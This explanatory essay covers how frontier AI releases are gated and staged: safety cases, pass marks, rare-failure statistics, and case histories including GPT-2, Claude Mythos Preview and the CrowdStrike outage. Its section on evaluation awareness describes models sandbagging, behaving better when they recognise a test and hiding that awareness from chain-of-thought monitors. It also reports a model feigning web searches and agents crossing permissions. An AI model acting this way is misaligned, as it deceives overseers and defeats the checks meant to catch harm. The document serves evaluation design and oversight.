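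Reading a model's chain of thought works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and such monitoring may be getting harder. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, mention that one of them had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. These models are among OpenAI's most capable, so the problem affects the audits that matter most.

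A gate can consider the safeguards around a model as well as whether the model is aligned. OpenAI's framework also allows a developer to argue that a model cannot cause severe harm because it lacks the necessary permissions or connections, or because people and other AI systems will catch it in time. Testers can check that a model has no network connection much more reliably than they can check that it is aligned. But customers pay for agents because of their permissions and connections, so the argument that a model lacks them gets weaker as a release widens.

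### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a way of combining the mixed evidence reviewers may have, such as a good capability result, a mediocre safeguard test and an audit that nobody fully trusts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

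OpenAI builds a safety case out of safety claims. Each claim consists of a specific assertion that evidence can test, the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A simple claim might be that a model cannot reach the internet during one particular training run. The evidence would be several weeks of failed attacks on the sandbox, and the main assumption would be that the isolation software has no flaw the attackers overlooked. If someone later finds such a flaw, the claim fails even though no test result has changed. With the assumption written down, people know when to stop relying on the claim.

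OpenAI applied the method to reinforcement learning in its guidelines of September 2026. According to 卜's article on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the case must cover alignment training, the sandbox and live monitoring. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, and the training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

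This is a good design on paper. People who write a safety case tend to collect evidence that supports it, and the dissent report gives someone the job of collecting evidence against it. Individual vetoes and automatic pauses also make it easier to stop than to continue. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, which is one reason the company wants outsiders to assess its safety cases. It has asked them to check whether the argument in a case holds and whether staff followed its conditions. The second check matters because even an excellent argument about a sandbox gives little assurance if an engineer left one machine unpatched.

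Safety cases for frontier models generally argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to try. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives this classification. Inability is the easiest to test, but developers are becoming less able to argue it as models improve.

### Why the pass mark should come first

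Suppose a company will count a model as harmless only if it fails at least 80 of 100 hacking exercises, and the model fails 77. Someone will object that two of the exercises were badly designed and that a third tested a skill no criminal needs. These objections may be right, but nobody would have examined the exercises so closely if the model had failed 83, so the errors people find will nearly always favour release. If the company wrote down the threshold beforehand, it must either stop the release or explain in writing why it is changing its mind.

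A gate's pass mark can be fixed and public but still set at the wrong level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the framework's first version, praised the idea of making development and deployment depend on test results "in a prespecified way". A later note in the post mostly withdraws that praise because of a worry that OpenAI had set the thresholds too high.

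OpenAI fixes its indicative thresholds in advance, but crossing one doesn't determine the outcome. The company decides by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. This is reasonable in that a broken test should not block a harmless model for months. Judgement is also the best available answer to MIRI's objection about incomplete lists, because an experienced tester may notice a danger that no test covers. But the same discretion is a problem when it lets a company waive a failed test. A better rule would let the company use judgement to hold back a model that passed every test, but not to release a model that failed one. If the test was at fault, the developer could repair it and run it again. Under this rule, the OpenAI staff who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off would have had a way to hold the release.

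When a threshold is vague, two careful and honest reviewers can read the same results and disagree about whether the model passed. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many of the thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The study graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and its standard is demanding for a young field. Still, much of the vagueness was avoidable, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

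OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the two documents describe the upper levels of cyber and biological capability in nearly the same words. This suggests that the thresholds did not come from a calculation of acceptable harm, since such different definitions of harm should have produced different thresholds.

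The most precisely measurable thresholds may give a warning too late. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for AI research if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This is easy to check, but the acceleration would have been under way for months before the model met the threshold. OpenAI therefore pairs it with an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though people could disagree for months about whether a model fits that description.

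A threshold also needs a written consequence. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have done so. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. But it continued some training and evaluation of Astra under stricter controls, and announced that it would now revise the framework. This complied with the rule only if the stricter controls count as the safeguards it had yet to specify. OpenAI was deciding what the Critical standard should be when it already had a model that might be Critical and had the most to lose from a delay.

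Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds, such as better tests or a new understanding of a threat, but revisions can also quietly remove a commitment. Under the first version of its framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. The second version dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. It replaced the score limit with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a matter of judgement. It also moved persuasion from the framework to other company policies.

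OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are better than none, but if every developer adopted the clause, the minimum safeguards for all of them would depend on the most careless developer.

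Under a safer procedure, developers would apply a relaxed threshold only to models that have not yet been tested, and publish the old wording beside the new with the reason for the change. Shared thresholds would help with the competitive problem. OpenAI has proposed shared checks, beginning with one on how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal leaves open both the threshold and what a developer must do to pass.

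### A worked example

The following example gate and all its numbers are invented. The gate decides whether a model that is good at cyberattacks can move from a limited preview to general availability. The developer and the evaluators agreed on every entry before testing began.

| Claim | Test | Tester | Pass mark | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even without safeguards, the model can't take over a well-defended network alone | 40 new simulated company networks, a version that never refuses, the best available tools, 20 attempts per network | Outside cybersecurity evaluator | No complete takeover | The preview ends and the developer treats the model as Critical |
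| The public can't get serious help with attacks | 20 expert attackers spend three weeks on 100 forbidden tasks, with partial knowledge of the safeguards | Outside attack team | At most 2 tasks completed | The developer repairs the safeguards and a new team repeats the whole test |
| Monitoring catches misuse that gets past refusals | 200 staged attacks hidden in preview traffic | Outside evaluator, without warning the monitoring staff | At least 190 caught within 30 minutes | The preview continues until monitoring passes with new staged attacks |
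| Defenders can still do ordinary security work | 500 legitimate requests taken from the preview | Panel of preview customers | At most 15 refused | The developer adjusts the filters and repeats the two safeguard tests above |
| The model touches only systems it has permission to use | 300 long tasks copied from preview work, each with a tempting shortcut through a forbidden system | Outside alignment evaluator with access to the model's reasoning | No deliberate crossing | The model goes back to monitored staff use while the developer finds the cause |

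The model must pass every row, so a high score in one cannot make up for a failure in another. If monitoring catches only 188 staged attacks, the preview continues, even though the result was close to the threshold. Without the row about defenders, a developer could pass the safeguard tests with a model that refuses everything to do with security, and the people who repair systems would lose a useful tool.

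Suppose the model only just passes the tests of refusals and monitoring, with about 1 in 50 forbidden tasks getting past the refusals and 1 in 20 attacks getting past monitoring. If the two kinds of failure are independent, about 1 malicious attempt in 1,000 gets past both. They probably aren't, since a request disguised well enough to fool the model may also fool the monitor, so the true rate is likely to be higher. Even at 1 in 1,000, a preview with 100 malicious attempts would probably have no successful ones, but a public release with a million would have about 1,000. Safeguards that were adequate for the preview can therefore be inadequate for the public release, so a pass mark should reflect the number of attacks the developer expects at the next stage.

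### When testers miss part of the ability

The reliability of the test in the first row of the table depends on how well testers draw out what the model can do. They may miss some of its abilities, a problem called under-elicitation, because they write poor instructions, give it the wrong tools or stop too soon. A pass therefore shows only that these testers could not produce the dangerous result with their equipment and budget, and someone else may produce it soon afterwards.

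A test with few attempts can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each try, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail. An attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. In a real attack the chance may be lower, because early failures may alert the defenders. Better tools can also raise a model's success rate above what the test measured. If the limit is 10% and the model scores 8%, tools that increase its success rate by a quarter bring it to the limit.

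The essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, about the framework's first version, argues that no small team, however skilled, can elicit a model's full capabilities the way the internet will after release. Developers should therefore assume that others can go beyond what the testers demonstrated, and set thresholds to allow for it. OpenAI accepts this premise and treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, but does not say how much higher the real ability may be. The gap probably varies a great deal between models and tasks, but an evaluator can still build in an explicit margin. If a 30% success rate would be dangerous and attackers might do three times as well as the testers, the threshold should be 10%.

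The margin must also cover capability gains between tests during training. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least once per doubling of effective training compute, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms. A model just under a threshold at one test could be well over it before the next.

METR found that company policies generally call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. Weaker tests give false reassurance. Testing properly means removing the model's refusals and giving it good tools. The model is then at its most dangerous, so the test needs a sandbox that can contain it. The Hugging Face incident happened during a test of this kind at OpenAI.

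A pass also goes out of date, because new scaffolds can make the same weights more capable. OpenAI says it watches for improvements in technique and reassesses as needed. A fixed expiry date would be stricter, because it would require retesting whether or not anyone thought it necessary.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested and may act differently as a result. The researcher Mikita Balesni was among the first to notice models doing this, according to Korbak and colleagues. Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. In a capability test, the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In an alignment audit, it may behave better than it would in real work.

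A model that behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested is more likely to pass the table's alignment test, even though it is no safer in real use. Suppose a model deliberately enters a forbidden system in 1% of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in the audit, the chance of 300 clean results would be only about 5%. If it recognised 90% of the tasks as tests and behaved perfectly in those, its apparent rate of misbehaviour would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of a clean audit would rise to about 74%. Adding tasks of the same kind would help only slowly, because the model would recognise most of those too.

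OpenAI's training guidelines call for tracking what the company calls metagaming, in which a model notices a test and adjusts its behaviour. An evaluator can search the chain of thought for remarks about tests and compare the model's behaviour on tasks with and without them. If the model misbehaves only when it makes no such remark, the average rate of misbehaviour across all tasks is misleading, and the rate for the tasks without remarks is the better guide. This comparison misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would make this problem worse, since it could remove the remarks without removing the awareness.

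For suspected sandbagging, OpenAI's framework tells testers to find a method that overcomes it or else assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. Alignment has no equally simple fallback, short of treating the model as untrustworthy and relying on restricted permissions and monitoring. At the lowest tier of OpenAI's provisional scale for loss of control, a model can tell that it is being tested if someone prompts it to consider this, and may underperform when told to. At the highest tier, it is so aware of its situation and so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. An audit is unlikely to establish that a model has reached the highest tier, because audits no longer work at that level, so the gate has to stop the model earlier, while tests are still effective.

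Evaluators can also make tests harder for the model to recognise. OpenAI wants authorised outside testing under realistic operating conditions, with agents facing real access controls and detection systems. Copying tasks from a preview, as in the invented gate, serves the same purpose. The preview provides another check, because the model is doing real work there. If the model oversteps its permissions more often in monitored preview sessions than in the audit, reviewers should use the preview rate instead of the audit result.

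## How much a limited release can reveal

A preview shows how a model behaves in real work, but only on the tasks its users bring. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a preview of a hundred thousand. Simple probability can be used to calculate how large a stage must be to reveal a fault of a given frequency. The assumptions behind this calculation fit ordinary software bugs fairly well but fit deliberate attacks badly.

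### The arithmetic of stage size

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, each independent of the others. The chance that it appears in none of n conversations is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the fault affects 1 conversation in 100,000, a preview of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of revealing it. With 100,000 conversations the chance is 63%, and with 300,000 it is 95%.

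Reviewers usually face the reverse problem: they have seen n clean conversations and want to know how common the fault could still be. The usual answer is the fault rate p at which n conversations would all be clean only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for complications they had not yet met, provided n was above 30. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain that a doctor who has seen no cases among n patients could quite possibly see three among the next n. A clinical trial of 3,000 patients will more often than not miss a side effect that affects one person in 5,000.

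After a million conversations without a fault, the true fault rate could still be three per million. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that would mean 3,000 faults a day.

| Clean conversations in the stage | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faults per day at a billion conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
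| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero. But they assume that someone would notice every fault. If monitoring catches only half of them, a million conversations provide as much evidence as half a million with perfect monitoring, and the bound doubles.

The conversations also have to be independent, and often they aren't, because one customer may send thousands of similar requests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) discusses the same problem in surveys where each person answers several questions. Treating every answer as independent generally makes the results look more certain than they are. In the worst case, a fault depends entirely on how a customer has set up the model, so a million conversations from 1,000 customers amount to only 1,000 trials, and 3 in every 1,000 later customers could have the fault.

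### The same calculation for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation did this arithmetic for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years.

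That is the easy case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one, or two months of driving, would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

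Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone. They called for simulation and other methods, pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one researcher objected that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Engineers would take many precautions in building such a car, so test-driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already have. The objection is fair, and a safety case would treat the results of a preview the same way. But it helps less with frontier models, because developers understand a neural network much less well than engineers understand brakes.

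AI developers can collect uses much faster than car companies can collect miles. A popular chatbot reaches 275 million conversations in hours or days. Judging those conversations is harder, because a subtly harmful answer, unlike a death on the road, usually isn't obvious.

### Forecasting faults that nobody has seen

Evaluators may be able to predict failures too rare to appear in a preview. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request for a dangerous recipe might draw 9,999 refusals and one useful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the fraction of useful replies the request's elicitation probability. It measures how likely the request is to cause a failure, even if the model refused the one time a tester tried it.

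The researchers then estimate how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. With 1,000 requests, an evaluator can measure the levels that the top 1% and top 0.1% reach, then extrapolate to the top 0.001%, the level to expect from the worst of 100,000 requests. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

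Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for help making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These are good results for predicting something nobody has observed, although a factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about chemical weapons. The method also assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may find new uses for it.

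*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, where it did worse. For all eleven models, it underestimated the highest probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. A forecast can fail this way when some kinds of prompt are too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release. If common prompts carry little information about those rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare ones from the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the models to fail more predictably, which cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

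Other researchers estimate rare failures by making them more common. Plain sampling is not feasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) push a model towards harmful answers by altering its internal activity, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, so 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it was asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it was asked each one 10,000 times.

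Their technique requires access to the model's internals, which few outsiders have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It can estimate the probability of a rare behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations by moving step by step towards more extreme cases. But the researchers tested it on excessively long and repetitive answers, using artificial prompts, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate what happens in deployment.

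OpenAI avoids artificial prompts by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write its own. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

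The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which engineers can reduce. Rarity is harder to overcome, and they note that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The formula above gives about a 10% chance of seeing it.

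Independent evaluators also have difficulty replaying conversations because, as OpenAI points out, companies usually can't share private ones. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for an outsider to roughly check a developer's forecasts.

### Checking the results every day

A preview may last for weeks, and the people running it will want to check the results every day. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look. At the usual 5% standard, one look will raise a false alarm about a harmless model one time in 20, and each further look increases the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reports a simulation with no real effect, in which researchers checked the data after every 10 respondents, up to 2,500. An ordinary test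 raised a false alarm at some point in about 35% of the runs. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary results "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously monitoring a test.

Sequential tests correct for this. In a simple version, the developer keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each conversation, it multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome if the model has become worse, divided by the probability if it hasn't. Suppose the old model had a fault in 1 conversation in 1,000 and the developer wants to detect a doubling. Each faulty conversation then doubles the score, and each clean one lowers it by about 0.1%. If the new model is no worse, the score's expected value never rises above 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every conversation and stop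 the release if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole stage. Detection takes roughly 8,000 conversations on average if the fault rate has doubled, and about 500 if it has risen tenfold.

In the same simulation, a sequential test kept false alarms below 5%. However, it is less sensitive at any one moment than an ordinary test that the developer runs once, at a time chosen beforehand. Its settings also have to be fixed before monitoring begins, for much the same reason that a gate's pass mark is set in advance.

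Repeated checking can also favour release, because a developer that checks the results every day and ends the stage as soon as they reach the pass mark gives a poor model many chances to pass. The developer should either fix the length of the stage beforehand or use a sequential test for passing as well as for failing. Tracking many faults at once causes a similar problem. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so each measure needs a stricter standard.

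### Canary releases and the CrowdStrike failure

Netflix runs its canary releases as controlled experiments, as Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian explain in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). The company randomly assigns a small share of its traffic to either the new version or a copy of the old one, and compares measures such as the delay between pressing play and the video starting. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) explains that the company halts the release and restores the old version if the new one performs worse. Netflix compares whole distributions as well as averages, because an update can make very long delays more common without changing the average. A language model can likewise get better on average while its worst answers get worse.

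The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows what can happen without a canary. The security company's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out files of rules for detecting new attacks, which did not go through the same stages because it regarded them as configuration data, not code.

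CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that was designed for 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. The company's tests missed this because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input. The first several files it sent to customers also used a wildcard there. On 19 July a new file contained a rule that needed the 21st input, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a value that didn't exist. The update disabled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that a computer system used by more than half of Britain's general practices also failed. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software was back online.

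A canary release would almost certainly have limited the damage to a small group of computers, because the crash was obvious and came soon after the update. CrowdStrike has since started releasing its rule files to successively wider groups, with a waiting period after each step. The earlier clean releases had given no such protection, however many computers had run them, because none had used the 21st input. In effect, n was zero for the condition that caused the crash. AI developers could make the same mistake by staging new models carefully while sending new system prompts or tools to everyone at once.

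Canaries work less well when faults appear only over time or at scale. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes updating the low-level software on machines in AI data centres. Early groups catch "loud failures", such as machines that don't restart, but many serious faults appear only when hundreds of chips work together at full load, or after hours of use. Vashishtha's team therefore tests each release on separate machines for several days first. One of his rollouts also halted automatically because too many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, so an automatic halt needs a record of existing faults.

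### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule of three treats a preview as a random sample of later use. Netflix comes close to such a sample by choosing canary users at random, but a preview for vetted partners does not, because the developer chooses the partners for being trustworthy or technically skilled.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with teenagers, and that teenagers account for 1% of public conversations but only 0.01% of those in a preview for businesses. A million preview conversations would include about 100 with teenagers, so the chance of seeing the fault even once would be about 10%. At a billion public conversations a day, the model would give the harmful advice 10,000 times a day, more than three times the upper bound that a preview with no sign of the fault would seem to establish.

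How much this matters depends on how different the users are. Williams and colleagues found that changes in conversations between successive ChatGPT models caused fairly small errors. For GPT-5.4, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the simulated computing environment had been perfect. But they compared one large chat service with itself a few months later, and they warn against assuming the same when a model gains major new abilities to act. Moving from vetted businesses to the general public is probably a much bigger change. A developer can reduce the problem by adding a stage in between that gives the model to a small random share of the public. Vetting is still useful before that stage, when the main worry is misuse.

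Attackers make preview traffic even less representative of public use, because they choose when to act. A criminal who finds a jailbreak during a preview has good reason to keep it secret until the model is public, when there is more to gain. A lack of visible attacks during the preview can therefore result from attackers waiting as much as from strong safeguards.

Evaluators cannot use the average failure rate in a preview to predict how often safeguards will fail once someone publishes a working attack, because failures are then no longer independent. Suppose only one prompt in 10 million defeats a model's safeguards. A preview of a million conversations will probably not include that prompt, but once someone posts it online, the success rate among malicious users could rise from almost nothing to nearly 100% in a day.

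A limited release can also be too short to reveal a harm, and adding users can make up for this only when the harm appears quickly. If a harm takes three months to appear, a one-month preview won't show it, however many users it has. For example, someone may come to depend on a chatbot gradually, and a security hole in code the model wrote may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it a year later.

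### Which faults a stage can catch

A limited release is best at revealing faults that are fairly common, easy to notice, quick to appear and as likely among early users as later ones. Crashes, needless refusals and frequent factual errors mostly fit this description. So would many cases of an agent overstepping its permissions, if the developer logs the agent's actions.

For rarer faults, the rule of three helps to decide how fast to widen access. If a stage of n uses shows no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is 3/n, so a next stage with ten times as many uses could plausibly produce up to 30 faults, however large n was. With good monitoring and an automatic halt, the developer would stop long before the thirtieth. The faults that occur before the halt may be acceptable if they are rude replies, and possibly even if they are deleted files that the customer can restore. If the fault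 is serious help with a biological weapon, even one occurrence is unacceptable, and no fault-free preview is large enough to justify the next stage. The case for release must then rest on evidence that the model lacks the ability to give such help, or on safeguards that have withstood expert attack.

Detecting slow harms requires following the early users after access widens. They will have used the model longest, so delayed problems should appear among them first. If the developer keeps track of who these users are and continues to compare them with people who joined later, it may have some weeks or months to act before the same harm reaches everyone else.

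## What happened when AI models were released in stages

The best-documented staged releases run from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its Astra models in 2026. In nearly all of them, the developer or the US government decided when to widen access. Outside testers often contributed evidence, but only one evaluation from outside the developer clearly changed a decision, and it came from the government department that had imposed the restriction.

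### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. The company had trained four versions and released them from smallest to largest, with 124 million weights in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI could study a small one before deciding whether to release the next. The nine months also gave the public time to become a little more suspicious of what they read.

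Most staged releases give more people access to the same model over time. OpenAI instead gave everyone a stronger model at each stage. Because it published the weights each time, it could not withdraw a model after release and could only withhold the larger ones it had not yet released.

Four outside institutions studied the models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story and asked people whether the result was credible. About 66% of ratings for the 355-million-parameter version were favourable, against about 75% for the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, close to the score for real articles. These samples were hand-picked. When the researchers automated the selection, the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. A staged release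 needs results like this one, which helped OpenAI predict what the next step would add.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it quickly learned to produce text consistent with each ideology. This training also made the output much harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI's own simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model but only 74% on the largest, although a better one later reached about 95%. OpenAI also monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, but no sign of anyone building a working tool. It acknowledged that it would probably not have seen a government or a sophisticated criminal group doing so.

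OpenAI made every release decision itself. The partners' work informed those decisions, but there was no pass mark, and it is unclear what finding would have stopped the release of the largest model. Withholding that model also had less effect by then, since students at Brown University had already published a similar one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because auditors chosen by the developer may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results.

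In 2025 OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as outsized. The lack of visible misuse supports that view, though nobody could have known it in February 2019. Finding out meant delaying the full release by nine months, which seems a fairly minor drawback for a model with few commercial uses at the time.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much more concrete evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools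 had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain important software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted better safeguards before offering the public any model of that class, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

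By 22 May, when Anthropic published its first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs of all kinds. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

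Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the programme. Many ran power, water, health or communications systems. Anthropic made the decision itself after consulting its partners, software maintainers and the US government. It stated that the new users had to meet its security requirements, but it named no test that the model had to pass. In October Anthropic replaced the programme with three permanent tiers of access for security professionals.

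An outside evaluation confirmed Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview but did not change it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Anthropic reported this in May, when the model had already been restricted for weeks.

### How long the head start lasted

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in April that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight model with similar skills came out sooner than that.

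On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It too staged its release, withholding the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then published the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over what people did with the model afterwards. Defenders had a head start of about five months.

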